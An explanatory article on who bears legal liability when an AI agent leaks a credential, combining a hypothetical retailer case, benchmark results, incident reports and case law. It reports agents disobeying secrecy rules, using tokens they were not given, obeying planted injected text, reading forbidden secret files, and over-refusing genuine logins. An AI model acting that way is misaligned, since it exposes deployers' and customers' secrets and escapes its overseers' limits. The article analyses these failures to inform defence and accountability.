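# Who is liable when an AI agent leaks a credential it was told to protect

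## What happens when an agent leaks a credential, and who could be asked to answer for it?

An AI agent is software built on an AI model that uses tools to take actions, such as reading files or sending messages, without a person approving each step. Businesses use agents to answer customers, write code and process orders. Much of that work happens inside systems that require a login, so agents need credentials. These are secrets such as passwords, access tokens, private keys and API keys (strings of characters that identify one program to another), and each one opens a system to whoever presents it. The people who set up an agent often tell it never to reveal these secrets, but agents sometimes do.

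When an agent leaks a credential and someone loses money, several companies may have contributed. One trained the model, another may have sold the software around it, a third configured the agent, and a fourth deployed it. No court appears to have ruled on who must pay in exactly this situation. For now, the answer has to come from existing law on employees, products, contracts and ordinary software, and from a few early lawsuits over agents that exceeded their limits.

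In a hypothetical case, a retailer runs a customer support agent that a contractor built for $150,000, using AI software that a vendor supplies for $48,000 a year. The agent's prompt, the standing instructions for the model, includes a rule never to reveal keys. The agent has a key to the retailer's cloud storage so that it can look up order files. When someone asks about a failed upload, the agent finds the log of the failure, which contains the key, and pastes the log into a public support thread. A stranger uses the key to run up $90,000 in cloud charges and copy the records of 40,000 customers.

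METR (2026), a research organisation that evaluates AI models, reported that an attacker stole one of its API keys in March 2026. One of its researchers was running agents on a personal cloud server when a flaw in the app silently switched off the login page, leaving the server open to the internet for several days. The attacker found the server and prompted an agent to reveal its key. Over the next three weeks, the attacker used the key to consume about $600,000 worth of credits that the model developer had given METR for free. METR does not mention telling the agent to keep the key secret, so the case shows how easily a key can be stolen from an agent, but not that the agent disobeyed an instruction.

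### How a key gets from a file to a public page

The model inside an agent works on the text in its context window, which holds the prompt, the conversation so far, and whatever the agent's tools have sent back. In the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), six national cyber security agencies point out that agents insert data from tools and stored memory into this window. A key that enters the window is text like any other, and the model can repeat it in anything it writes.

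Careful programmers keep keys out of their code by storing them in a configuration file or an environment variable, a named setting that the operating system passes to a running program. But an agent running on the same machine can often read both. In *Agent Authenticator*, Ganesan (2026) describes how coding agents inherit whatever credentials sit in a developer's environment. He notes that most of these are bearer secrets, which anyone who holds them can use from any machine for everything they permit. He cites an analysis of 5,205 open-source MCP servers, which connect agents to outside services. Of these, 88% require credentials, 53% rely on fixed keys or personal tokens, and only 8.5% use OAuth, a standard that lets a service issue limited, expiring access.

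Credentials often get from a file into the context window through leftover debugging code. In *How Your Credentials Are Leaked by LLM Agent Skills*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) sampled 17,022 "skills", add-on packages of written instructions and code that give an agent new abilities. They searched them for risky handling of secrets, ran the suspicious ones in isolation with fake credentials, and confirmed leaks in 520. Among skills whose developers had been careless rather than malicious, 73.5% of the problems came from logging and other output that exposed secrets. For example, a developer might print a token to the screen to check that a login works, then forget to remove the line. In ordinary software the token appears on the developer's own screen, but agent frameworks capture printed output and feed it to the model, so a user can get the token by asking for it. One skill for Google's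 office software printed two login tokens this way. These figures count faulty skills, not how often agents reveal secrets they were told to protect.

Kenney, Ahmadi and colleagues (2026), in *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary*, divide a leak into five stages, and the retailer's leak fits them. The first is introduction, when somebody puts a reusable key where the agent's tools can use it. The second is propagation, when the upload tool writes the key into an error log and the agent reads the log and copies the key into the conversation history. The third is the trigger, which here is the question about the upload. The fourth is execution, when the stranger uses the key for whatever it allows. The fifth is persistence, when the key keeps working outside the retailer's systems until someone cancels it. Deleting the support post would not help once anyone has copied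 it. Chen and colleagues found that keys which developers had removed from 107 public code repositories were still in more than 50 independent copies.

No attacker had to trick the retailer's agent, but in other cases an attacker does so by prompt injection, which means planting text in material the agent will read so that the model treats it as an order. Ganesan describes a 2026 incident in which a crafted title on a proposed code change hijacked several coding agents, which then leaked secrets through the site that hosted the code. The difference matters in law because a deliberate wrongdoer then intervenes before the leak, earlier in the chain of events between the company's carelessness and the harm.

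Agents also put secrets on public pages with no support thread involved. *Agents in the Wild* (2026), a study of Moltbook, a social network where AI agents post, counted 572 strings formatted like API keys from 101 agents. Some of the strings may never have been working keys.

### Instructions and enforced controls

The retailer's rule against revealing keys was an instruction, meaning a restriction written in a prompt or rules file for the model to follow. An enforced control uses other software to block an action, whatever the model decides. Much of the legal argument about leaked credentials depends on whether the company relied on an instruction or an enforced control.

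Anthropic also distinguishes between instructions and enforcement in the documentation for its coding agent, Claude Code. It tells customers that the program, not the model, enforces permission rules, so text in a prompt or in the project's rules file affects what the model tries to do but not what the program allows. OWASP, a non-profit that publishes software security guidance, says in *LLM07:2025 System Prompt Leakage* that a system prompt is neither a secret nor a security control and should not contain credentials. IMDA, Singapore's infocomm and media authority, advises companies in its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) to prevent an agent from calling a tool rather than tell it in a prompt not to.

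An agent's promise to follow an instruction adds no protection, since the promise is only more text. A physician building a medical app described an example in *Security post-mortem & suggestion*, a post on Google's AI developer forum. The physician had told a coding agent to flag unsafe practices, and the agent confirmed in writing that it would. It then produced a configuration that exposed an API key in the app's public web code, and it didn't flag the risk. Someone took the key and ran up about $6,700 in charges. This is one user's account, but it is plausible.

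The retailer had several enforced controls to choose from. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026), a survey of agent security, lists short-lived keys tied to a single task, vaults that release secrets only on request, regular replacement of keys, and software that strips secrets from prompts, stored memory and logs. A filter that removed anything shaped like a key before the log reached the model would probably have been enough here. According to the survey, stronger controls also add engineering work and can make an agent less useful, which will matter wherever the legal test is whether a precaution was reasonable.

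A more thorough design keeps the key away from the model. In the version that Kenney and colleagues tested, the model names a service, and separate software attaches the key to the outgoing request only if it is going to that service's configured address. All 16 of their checks passed. The key never appeared where the agent's code could look, and it was never sent to an unrelated site. The test was small, and the researchers work for Corvic, the company that makes the product. They acknowledge that an agent that cannot see a key can still misuse the access it gives. On their own risk scale, the danger from a secret pasted into a prompt falls from 25 to 4, but the danger from a connection with too much power falls only from 20 to 15.

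Enforced controls can be bypassed too. Anthropic warns that a rule blocking a command works by matching the command's text, so the same program can still run if it is started another way. Anthropic says such a rule "isn't a security boundary around the program" and points customers to sandboxing, which restricts file and network access directly.

### The parties and what each controls

The model developer is the company that trains the AI model. It controls how reliably the model follows instructions and resists manipulation, and it decides what to tell customers about the model's weaknesses. It does not directly control which keys a shop gives its support agent.

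A vendor supplies a model or agent software on standard terms, and may also be the model developer. It chooses the default settings, what the software logs, and which enforced controls a customer can switch on. The agent builder is the firm or contractor that designs and configures an agent for a particular customer. In the retailer's case, the builder wrote the prompt, connected the storage tool, and chose how the agent would get the key.

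The deployer, here the retailer, is the business that puts the agent to work and gives it access to company systems. It can issue a key that opens only the order files or one that opens everything. It can also keep the agent out of public threads, watch for unusual cloud charges and cancel a key. Users type the requests, and sometimes a user is also the employee who set up the agent. The user who asked about the failed upload had no control over the key and no reason to know it existed.

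An outsider is a person or company that was harmed by the leak but has no contract with the party it wants to sue. The same person can be an outsider to the builder and a customer of the retailer.

Companies often fill more than one of these roles. A retailer with its own engineers, for example, may be both builder and deployer. IMDA's map of the chain also lists platform providers and tool suppliers separately, and either could have written the code that put the key in the log. IMDA says that organisations deploying agents remain accountable for what the agents do, and tells them to use contracts to divide duties with their suppliers. This governance advice does not determine who pays damages.

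Proving which party's choice caused a leak can be difficult. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partner agencies warn that an agent may act differently on prompts that look the same, and that scattered logs and long chains of delegation make its decisions hard to trace. The retailer's case is easier than most because the public thread preserves the message. It would still take evidence to show why the key was in the log and who should have noticed.

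### The legal routes

Businesses usually look first to the contract between them. A party that broke a promise in it, such as a promise to build the agent with reasonable skill, may owe the other compensation. The contract may also include a liability cap, which limits how much one party can recover from the other, or an indemnity, which is a promise to cover another party's losses or the claims made against it.

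Negligence is liability for harm caused by failing to take reasonable care where care was owed. A claim does not require a contract. A recurring difficulty is that courts often treat pure economic loss more restrictively than physical harm. Pure economic loss is financial loss that does not follow from injury to a person or damage to property.

Vicarious liability makes one party answer for another's wrong because of their relationship, as an employer does for an employee. Working mainly from US law, Gabison and Xian note in *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems* (2025) that hiring an independent contractor does not normally trigger it. They think negligence rules combined with vicarious liability may become suitable for AI agents as the agents grow more autonomous. But they concede that an AI agent, unlike a human agent, cannot agree to work for anyone, so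 the comparison with an employee remains an analogy.

Product liability covers harm from defective products. Gabison and Xian explain that in the US, a defect can lie in the design, the manufacture or the warnings. Liability is often strict, meaning the claimant does not have to prove carelessness. Product liability is hard to apply to software because software resembles a product in some ways and a service in others.

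Data protection law requires organisations that handle personal information to keep it secure and, in many places, to report breaches. The best-known example, the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation, lets regulators impose fines and affected people claim compensation. In the retailer's case, this law applies to the 40,000 customer records.

Computer crime law punishes access to a system without permission, and some statutes, including the US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, also let certain victims sue. These laws apply most clearly to the stranger who used the leaked credential. Victims often cannot find that person or collect damages from them, so they seek compensation from the companies behind the agent.

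### Whose loss is it?

Besides the cost of the stranger's use of the key, the retailer spent $210,000 investigating the leak and notifying customers. Customers' claims add another $300,000.

| Loss | Amount | Who bears it first |
|---|---:|---|
| Cloud charges | $90,000 | The retailer |
| Investigation and notices | $210,000 | The retailer |
| Customers' claims | $300,000 | The customers |
| Total | $600,000 | |

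The first two items, $300,000 in all, are the retailer's own loss. Whether a business that chose to use an agent can recover such a loss from those who built or supplied it depends first on the contracts. Suppliers often tie liability caps to the fees they receive, and the retailer's loss is twice what it paid the builder and more than six years of the vendor's fees.

The customers whose data leaked can first seek their $300,000 from the retailer, because they dealt with it directly. They have no contract with the builder, the vendor or the model developer, so a claim against any of those companies would need another legal basis. The loss averages $7.50 each across 40,000 people, so few would sue alone.

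If the retailer pays those claims, the $300,000 loss shifts to the retailer, which may then try to recover it from the builder or the vendor. That second dispute has its own rules, so a customer can have a good claim against the retailer even if the retailer cannot recover the money from anyone else.

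## How often do agents disclose credentials they were told to protect?

No study appears to have measured how often agents in ordinary business use reveal a credential they were explicitly told to protect. In the closest laboratory tests, agents given such an instruction leaked in 0% to 72% of attempts, depending on the model, the task and the wording.

A rate on its own does not say who should pay, because a leak can come from four kinds of failure. The retailer's storage key could have leaked in any of these ways:

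- The prompt tells the agent never to reveal keys, and the model pastes the log anyway. The builder or deployer chose to rely on an instruction, and the model developer may have overstated how reliably the model follows one.
- The retailer lists the log folder in a file that it believes will keep the agent out, but the program never reads that file. The vendor may have encouraged the mistake, or whoever set up the agent may have made it alone.
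- The retailer switches on the vendor's filter for secrets, and a bug in the filter lets the key through. This points to the vendor.
- A stranger poses as an engineer and persuades the agent to hand over the key. The stranger is the main wrongdoer, but someone also gave the agent a key that it could hand over.

An agent that is deceived by a stranger may also be breaking an instruction, and most of the test data come from cases that involve both.

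### Agents that meet a fake login page

*CredLeakBench* (Ahmed, Fioresi and colleagues, 2026) gave seven models a simulated web browser and fake passwords and personal records for 15 fictional services. In the 512 "directed" scenarios, a user gives the agent a web address and asks it to log in. In the 256 "autonomous" scenarios, the agent sorts an inbox and nobody asks it to log in to anything. Half of each set involves phishing, which uses fake messages or pages to collect passwords, and the other half consists of matching genuine requests.

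The researchers counted a leak only when the agent submitted account information to an unauthorised page. They counted a false refusal when the agent submitted nothing on a genuine page. They ran the main tests three times.

All seven models leaked credentials in both settings. In the directed setting, leak rates ranged from 19.9% for Claude Sonnet 5 to 76.7% for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small model that anyone can download. The models leaked less when sorting an inbox, but they also did less of the legitimate work. Claude Opus 4.8's leak rate fell from 31.2% to 1.8%, while its false refusals rose from 6.6% to 88.3%. The change of task caused these shifts, not a stricter instruction. An agent that rarely logs in has few chances to give a password to the wrong site, but it is of little use to a business that needs it to log in.

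### What the instructions changed

The same benchmark varied the agent's standing instructions. One told the agent to act safely and use good judgement. Another told it to compare each page's domain (the main part of the web address) with the organisation's official domain and stop if they differed. In the inbox setting, a "vault policy" told the agent to enter personal data only on pages whose domain exactly matched the account's official domain. Ahmed and colleagues describe this policy as a behavioural instruction that no software enforced. The table shows how often agents leaked in the phishing scenarios.

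| Model | Login task, no guidance | Login task, general safety advice | Login task, domain check | Inbox task, no guidance | Inbox task, vault policy |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 46.9% | 53.6% | 12.0% | 0.0% | 3.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 31.2% | 23.4% | 12.5% | 2.1% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5-mini | 71.9% | 70.3% | 22.4% | 19.8% | 15.6% |
| GPT-5.6-luna | 83.3% | 75.5% | 20.3% | 43.8% | 12.5% |
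| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 64.1% | 59.4% | 25.0% | 16.7% | 6.2% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 86.5% | 85.9% | 54.7% | 59.4% | 21.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 83.9% | 88.5% | 71.9% | 53.1% | 46.9% |

General safety advice did little. No model improved by more than eight percentage points, and two leaked more often. The instruction to check the domain reduced leaks in all seven models, and five of them also completed more genuine logins. Some of the improvement may have come from the list of official domains, which agents received only with this instruction.

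The vault policy reduced leaks in six of the seven models. Opus 4.8's leak rate rose from zero to 3.1%, about three leaks in 96 runs, which could be chance. The policy's effect on useful work varied by model. GPT-5.6-luna's false refusals fell from 87.5% to 40.6%, while Gemini 3.6 Flash's rose from 31.2% to 87.5%.

The instruction's wording may have caused some of the remaining leaks. One of the eight types of phishing page showed the correct domain over an unencrypted connection, which the benchmark treats as unauthorised. An agent that compared the domains as instructed would find a match and log in. An agent that leaked in all of those cases and no others would have a leak rate of 12.5%. With the domain check, Opus 4.8 scored 12.0% and Sonnet 5 scored 12.5%, so both may have followed the instruction almost perfectly and leaked because it didn't cover unencrypted connections. In a lawsuit,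 that would shift attention from the model to whoever wrote the prompt.

The five commercial models also leaked less often when users asked them to verify an address before logging in. They leaked in 8% to 20% of directed phishing runs, compared with 33% to 63% when users made a neutral request. But the request to verify raised Sonnet 5's failure rate on genuine logins from 1.0% to 51.6%.

These agents had to decide which site should receive a password. The retailer's agent had a simpler rule, since nobody in a support thread should ever receive the storage key. A complete ban may be easier for a model to follow than a rule with conditions. But the retailer's customer never asked for a key, so nothing in the request would have alerted the agent to the danger. Because of these differences, the benchmark's percentages can't be used to estimate how likely the retailer's agent was to leak the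 key. They do show that a model can leak credentials despite a clear written rule about them.

### A rules file tested beside an enforced control

Programmers often write instructions for coding agents in a rules file, a text document in the project that the agent loads when it starts work. Martin Paul Eve wrote on his blog, eve.gd, in April 2026 that a colleague's rules file included an instruction for Claude not to read the file containing his secrets. Claude read it anyway, which would have sent the contents to Anthropic's servers, though not to the public. Eve does not establish that the colleague's code editor had loaded the rules file, so the model may have disobeyed the instruction or never received it. Each explanation suggests a different company was at fault.

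Dhuri (2026), in *Markdown Is Not a Firewall*, ran a more controlled test. Dhuri, an independent researcher, published his hypotheses and scoring code before starting. Four coding agents worked on small programming projects with no rules file, with a 278-word rules file, or with a neutral file of about the same length. Three of the agents also met four temptations:

- After the approved route to a service refused a request, another route, marked "do not use", would have completed the job.
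- A destructive shortcut was available, and a powerful access token sat in a file that the task did not require.
- Text planted in the project told the agent to send its own token to another address.
- The project recommended an unnecessary software package.

For these tests, the rules file included an extra rule about the temptation being tested. In the first three tests, Dhuri also used a gate, a filter with no AI model that blocked and logged forbidden requests to a mock service.

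Agents tried to cross a forbidden boundary in 5 of 90 gated runs, three without the rules file and two with it. All five attempts came from OpenCode, an agent program running a DeepSeek model, and the gate blocked every request. Forbidden requests reached the mock service in 7 of another 45 runs, which had the neutral file and no gate, although the service itself refused three. In two of those seven runs, the agent sent its access token to the address in the planted text.

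One result suggests that a written rule can reduce an agent's misuse of credentials but may not eliminate it. The extra rule for the destructive shortcut said "never use a credential you were not given for the task." In all five runs without the rules file, OpenCode used a token it had found. In five runs with the file, it tried to do so only once, with an administrator's token from a backup file, and the gate stopped it before the token reached the service.

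Dhuri had planned to run the groups with and without the rules file both behind the gate and in the open. By mistake, his script ran them only behind the gate, so he could not measure whether the file alone would have kept agents from crossing. Each group had only 15 runs per temptation, and he drew no formal conclusion about the difference between three attempts and two. He had also turned off the vendors' permission prompts, so the experiment did not test what those prompts would have stopped.

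Another setup mistake caused a real exposure. Dhuri's software left API keys from four companies where every agent could read them. One agent, working with the neutral file, listed its environment and printed all four. No agent used another company's key, but the incident resembles the retailer's leak because the agent displayed secrets while doing other work.

The same rule can also affect models differently. Two rules in Dhuri's file conflicted on some programming tasks. Three agents prioritized the task, but Codex CLI, OpenAI's coding agent, applied a rule about repeated requests so strictly that its score on his tests fell from 99.0% to 67.7%. A business that switches models, or whose vendor switches them automatically, cannot assume its old prompt will have the same effect.

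*CredLeakBench* tested Opus 4.8, the two GPT-5 models and Gemini 3.6 Flash. In October 2026, Dhuri's agents were already running newer models that supersede these: Claude Opus 5.5, gpt-6.1-sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash. Newer models may leak less, but Dhuri's test cannot establish that because it was small and used different tasks.

### Restrictions the product does not honour

Developers often keep a project's keys in a configuration file named .env. They list it in another file, .gitignore, so that Git, the standard tool for sharing code, leaves it out of what they publish. They may naturally expect a coding agent to offer a similar way to exclude the file.

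The Register's *Claude Code ignores ignore rules meant to block secrets* (2026) reports that Claude, when asked how to keep it from reading a .env file, recommended listing the file in .claudeignore and said that Claude Code would then refuse to read it. The Register tested this with sample secrets in version 2.1.12, and the agent read them on request. A deny rule in the program's settings file did block access. Anthropic did not respond to The Register's request for comment.

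Anthropic now warns in its documentation that a .claudeignore file "has no effect" and tells users to move its entries into deny rules. The warning could matter a great deal in a dispute. Customers who relied on the product's own wrong advice in early 2026 have a reasonable complaint against Anthropic, but those who make the same mistake after the warning will have more trouble blaming anyone else, at least if the warning was easy to find.

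Even the recommended deny rules leave gaps. Anthropic says that a rule against reading a file does not stop a script from opening it, or a search of the whole folder that never names the file. Claude Code also accepts a deny rule that names its search tool and a particular folder, but does not apply the rule to searches there. Anthropic's sandbox can stop scripts from reading the file, but it is off by default. The University of Vermont warns Claude Code users that a control on one path to a secret may not cover another.

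The vendor can use these published limits to argue that it told customers what each control covers, but an injured customer can use them to argue that the vendor knew most people would leave the stronger protection off.

### Enforced controls that fail

Businesses can set a data loss prevention rule that stops Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant for office work, from processing documents and emails labelled "confidential". In early 2026, a coding error let Copilot use labelled emails in the Sent Items and Drafts folders anyway, according to Office365ITPros' *Code Error Allowed Copilot Chat to Expose Confidential Information* (2026). No change in a customer's wording could have prevented this. Customers reported the problem on 21 January, and Microsoft was rolling out a fix by 10 February. TahawulTech cited a Microsoft notice that Copilot had summarised such emails even where a customer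 had set up such a rule.

The harm may have been small. Microsoft insisted that users saw only information they already had permission to see, according to UNB's *Microsoft admits Copilot error exposed some confidential emails*. The reports concern confidential emails in general, not credentials, and do not describe an outsider obtaining anything.

Even so, the fault separates the customer's conduct from the vendor's more clearly than the other examples do. These customers had used an enforced control, as security experts advise, and the vendor's code failed. Office365ITPros, which publishes guides for Microsoft administrators, also pointed out that confidential messages routinely end up in Sent Items, so checking that folder before release seemed an easy test. A claimant would use this point to argue that the vendor had been careless.

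### Outsiders who deceive the agent

Okta, which sells software for managing logins, has published several demonstrations of agents giving up secrets. In *Phishing the agent*, Kirk and Daly (2026) tested OpenClaw, an open-source agent program, with different models. In one test, an agent whose only task was to fill in an enquiry form on a mock website put all its stored credentials, including passwords and an API key, in the email address field. It used a small model whose makers had deliberately left out the usual safety training, so the result is weak evidence about mainstream products.

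Another demonstration used Claude Sonnet 4.6 and assumed that an attacker had already taken over the user's messaging account. The agent agreed not to post a login token in the chat because of the risk, but disclosed it indirectly after the attacker cleared the agent's recent context. In a third test, an agent revealed a token when asked, then immediately warned that the user should cancel it. These systems can evidently recognise a danger and still fail to avoid it.

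Kirk and Daly's demonstrations are good evidence that such leaks are possible, but a poor basis for estimating how common they are. Kirk and Daly also saw agents refuse, and they report no failure rates. Okta has a commercial interest in the problem. Sonnet 5 has since replaced the Claude models named in the tests, Sonnet 4.5 and 4.6.

*Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) describes a two-week study in which twenty AI researchers interacted with agents that had email accounts and could run commands. Many of the researchers tried to make the agents fail. The paper's eleven case studies include agents that obeyed people who were not their owners and agents that disclosed sensitive information. The paper also reports unsuccessful attempts to make the agents fail. The agents used Kimi K2.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, and newer versions have replaced at least the Claude model.

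Attackers who use deception can also exploit a flaw in the product. The OECD's *Critical SearchLeak Vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot Exposes Sensitive Data* (2026) describes a weakness that let attackers steal emails and authentication codes with specially made links. The attack combined prompt injection with ordinary web security flaws, and Microsoft has since patched the weakness. A victim could blame the attacker, and could also ask whether Microsoft should have found the weakness first.

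### Leaks through ordinary software

Some leaks occur without the model mishandling any instruction. Of the 520 leaky add-on skills that Chen and colleagues found, 437 were the result of careless programming, and developers with malicious intent wrote the other 83.

The researchers ran each suspicious skill three times on ordinary work and three times with hostile text in the material it read. Among the 437 negligent skills, 237 showed signs of a leak under attack but in no more than one ordinary run. The other 200 showed signs of a leak in at least two of the three ordinary runs, without any attack. This distinction would help a court decide whether an outsider's act or the developer's carelessness was the main cause of a leak.

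About 3.1% of the skills in the sample had a problem. A business that installed 20 at random would have a 46% chance of getting at least one faulty skill. Businesses do not choose at random, and popular skills may be safer, but a deployer that installs skills without checking them is taking a noticeable risk.

Claude Code has also exposed credentials through saved command approvals. When a user approves a command and chooses not to be asked again, the program saves the approval in a settings file inside the project. If the command contains a password, the file can contain it too, and publishing the project then publishes the password. Telling the model never to reveal a credential would not remove one from that file. Smith (2026), in *The Convenience Click That Put 2,539 Secrets on Public GitHub*, reports that the security company Apiiro traced 2,539 secrets in 1,994 public code repositories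 to these saved approvals.

Together AI, which runs AI models for other businesses, disclosed in November 2026 that its own coding agent had put a credential in a public code repository. Faisal (2026) reports in *Together AI Says Its Own Coding Agent Leaked Customer Prompts* that the credential opened a private collection of customers' prompts, which an outsider downloaded. It is unclear whether anyone had told the agent to protect the credential. Otherwise, the incident resembles the retailer's, since both involve an agent, a public page, a stranger and customers' data.

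### Can a competent firm say it did not expect this?

Under negligence law, liability generally depends on whether a reasonable business would have foreseen this kind of harm and guarded against it. A claimant does not need to show that the business could have predicted the exact message or failure rate.

By late 2026, a professional agent builder could not easily claim that it didn't expect an instruction to fail, because the risk was public knowledge in the industry. OWASP, IMDA and the model vendor Anthropic had all warned against relying on prompts for security. In September, OpenAI, which also sells models, disclosed that its models had used leaked keys and uploaded data publicly, as Kovacs (2026) reported in *OpenAI Says Its Models Searched GitHub for Leaked API Keys During Training*.

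The firm's best reply is that instructions often work. Specific instructions greatly reduced leaks in *CredLeakBench*, and a builder that had tested its own agent thoroughly could point to a low failure rate. But a low rate can produce regular leaks in a busy system. If the retailer's agent reads 10,000 logs containing keys each year and leaks a key from one in every thousand, it will leak ten keys annually. A builder that knew those numbers would have expected a leak, even though any single conversation was very likely to be safe.

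The reply is stronger for some defendants than for others. A small shop that buys a finished agent may have no programmers and no reason to read security research. Someone who asked the product how to protect a file and received a false answer had good reason to trust it. A court should also judge a company by what it could have known when it set up the agent and while it kept the agent running. Customers who used Microsoft's data loss rule can say they did not expect it to fail, because they had chosen an enforced control and could not inspect its code.

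A builder might argue instead that nobody yet knows how to secure agents fully. In *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy*, Jha, Anand and colleagues (2026) reviewed 142 studies of AI-assisted programming and found that most proposed defences rely on the model's judgement. They list enforceable limits on an agent's authority as an unsolved research problem. This is a fair defence against a demand for perfect security, but it does little for the retailer's builder, because a narrower key and a filter on the log were ordinary precautions that did not depend on solving that problem.

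## Can a company defend itself by saying that the agent disobeyed?

A company that should have expected leaks may still point out that it forbade them. The retailer, for example, could cite the line in its prompt about never revealing keys. It could argue that the agent, not the retailer, broke that rule, but this excuse has almost no legal support. It could also offer the line as evidence of care, showing that it saw the danger and took a precaution. That evidence can help the retailer's case, though it can also hurt it.

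### An airline that disowned its chatbot

The best-known ruling on this defence is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), from British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal. When Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, Moffatt looked on Air Canada's website for a bereavement fare, a discount for people travelling because of a death in the family. The site's chatbot answered that passengers who had already travelled could apply within 90 days of the ticket's issue, but linked to the airline's actual policy, which ruled out applications after the trip. Moffatt relied on the chatbot, paid full price for two flights and asked for the discount within the 90 days. Air Canada refused, although an employee admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words."

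Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its "agents, servants, or representatives", including a chatbot, but gave no reason. The tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, wrote that this amounted to calling the chatbot a separate legal entity, a claim that people often attribute to the airline itself. He found the argument "remarkable" and rejected it because the chatbot was "still just a part of Air Canada's website." He considered the airline responsible for everything on its site, whether it came from a fixed page or a chatbot.

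Rivers held Air Canada liable for negligent misrepresentation, which means carelessly giving false information to someone who reasonably relies on it. The airline owed Moffatt a duty of care because it was selling Moffatt a service, and it had not taken reasonable care to ensure the chatbot was accurate. Customers had no reason to check one part of the site against another. Rivers awarded Moffatt C$650.88, the difference between what Moffatt paid and what the discounted flights would have cost. Interest and fees brought the total to C$812.02.

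The decision does not bind any court. *Air Canada’s Chatbot case* (Law360 Canada) likens the tribunal to Ontario's Small Claims Court. Rivers decided the dispute on written submissions, Moffatt had no lawyer, and an employee represented the airline. Sookman (2024), in *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, describes the ruling as an incremental step from earlier law on companies' liability for pre-programmed tools.

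Moffatt's case also doesn't really test the disobedience defence. Air Canada told the tribunal nothing about how its chatbot worked, so nobody knows whether the airline had given it the correct refund rule. Rivers therefore never had to consider whether a clear instruction would have counted as reasonable care. The retailer's customers could not make Moffatt's claim, because they did not rely on anything the agent wrote. Their loss came from a post that most of them never saw. They could still cite the ruling for the simpler point that a business cannot treat its own software as a separate party.

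### The defence that California removed

The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 316* (2025), or AB 316, put a similar principle into statute by adding section 1714.46 to the state's Civil Code. It took effect on 1 January 2026.

Clause (a) defines artificial intelligence as an engineered or machine-based system that varies in its autonomy and infers from its input how to generate outputs. The retailer's agent clearly fits this definition, but a simple filter that deletes any text that looks like a key probably does not, because it applies a fixed rule.

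Clause (b) bars any defendant who "developed, modified, or used" AI that allegedly harmed the plaintiff from asserting that "the artificial intelligence autonomously caused the harm to the plaintiff." This covers the model developer, the agent builder and the deployer. A vendor that only resells another company's software might argue that it did not develop, modify or use the AI. The wording does not limit the clause to claims by outsiders or to physical injury, so customers could use it against the retailer, and the retailer could use it against the builder.

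Under clause (c), defendants can still raise any other affirmative defence, meaning a reason not to pay even if the plaintiff proves the basic claim. They can also present evidence about causation, foreseeability, or the fault of "any other person or entity." So the builder could still rely on a liability cap in its contract, and the retailer could still try to show that the builder let the key be recorded in the log. The retailer could not ask a jury to assign part of the blame to the agent, because the agent is neither a person nor an entity.

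AB 316 does not make anyone liable by itself. The retailer's customers would still have to prove that the retailer owed them a duty of care, breached it and caused a loss that the law compensates. *AB 316* (2025), an analysis for legislators by the staff of the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, says that the bill "does not alter the basis for liability." The bill removed a theoretical defence that nobody appeared to have used in California and that would probably have failed.

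TechNet, a technology industry group, objected to an earlier draft of the bill, warning that it would risk imposing strict liability and would eliminate arguments about foreseeability, careful design and user error. Much of that objection doesn't apply to the enacted text, which includes clause (c). The committee's summary of the earlier draft contains nothing like that clause.

It is less clear how courts will treat a defendant that says it told the agent not to leak the credential. The committee's staff noted that employers are not vicariously liable for workers who act outside the scope of their duties, and asked whether owners of a "rogue AI" would claim the same. If a retailer argues only that it forbade the leak and the agent did it anyway, a court should reject the defense because it amounts to blaming the agent's autonomy. Clause (c) does protect arguments about foreseeability, so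 the retailer could still argue that no careful company could have foreseen such a leak.

These arguments will be hard to separate when the unforeseen event is the agent's own behaviour. The legislature's Judiciary Committee expected the bill to stop defendants from arguing that an AI had acted unforeseeably, but the final text lets them present evidence on foreseeability. Courts may get an early chance to decide in the lawsuits against OpenAI over a July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models.

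### Workers who break the rules

The idea of acting outside one's duties comes from vicarious liability, which makes even a careful employer liable, but only for what employees do in the course of their work. A written prohibition can't end that liability, because then every employer would write one.

English judges refused to allow this in 1862, in *Limpus v London General Omnibus Company*. The driver of a horse-drawn bus pulled across the path of a rival company's bus and caused an accident. His employer had given its drivers a card saying that they "must not on any account race with or obstruct another omnibus." The trial judge told the jury that the company was liable if the driver had acted for his employer's purposes, but not if he had acted for a purpose of his own. The jury found against the company, and the appeal court upheld the verdict despite the card. The driver had done his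 job in a forbidden way, but he was still doing his job. (In 2024 the EU's Court of Justice took a comparable view under data protection law, when a company blamed a worker for ignoring its instructions.)

An employer can escape liability when the worker has abandoned the employer's business altogether. According to 5RB's *WM Morrison Supermarkets plc (Appellant) v Various Claimants (Respondents)*, the British supermarket chain Morrisons asked Andrew Skelton, a senior IT auditor, to send payroll data on 126,000 employees to its external auditor. Skelton, who resented the company for disciplining him, kept a copy and published much of it online. Employees sued Morrisons and won in the lower courts. The Supreme Court unanimously reversed those decisions, according to the UKSC Blog's *New Judgment WM Morrison Supermarkets plc v Various Claimants [2020] UKSC 12* (2020). The court held that publishing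 the data was not part of Skelton's "field of activities", because Morrisons had not authorised him to do it.

The retailer never authorised its agent to publish a key, but that alone doesn't put it in the same position as Skelton's employer, because the bus company never authorised racing either. Skelton's case was different because he was pursuing a grudge against his employer. The retailer's agent was doing the job it was given, answering a customer in a support thread, and it included something forbidden in the answer. If the agent were an employee, its conduct would look much more like the bus driver's than Skelton's.

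If a stranger had instead posed as an engineer and talked the agent into giving up the key, the leak would have served the stranger's purpose. But the closest human comparison is a clerk deceived by a fraudster, and that clerk is still trying to do the employer's work.

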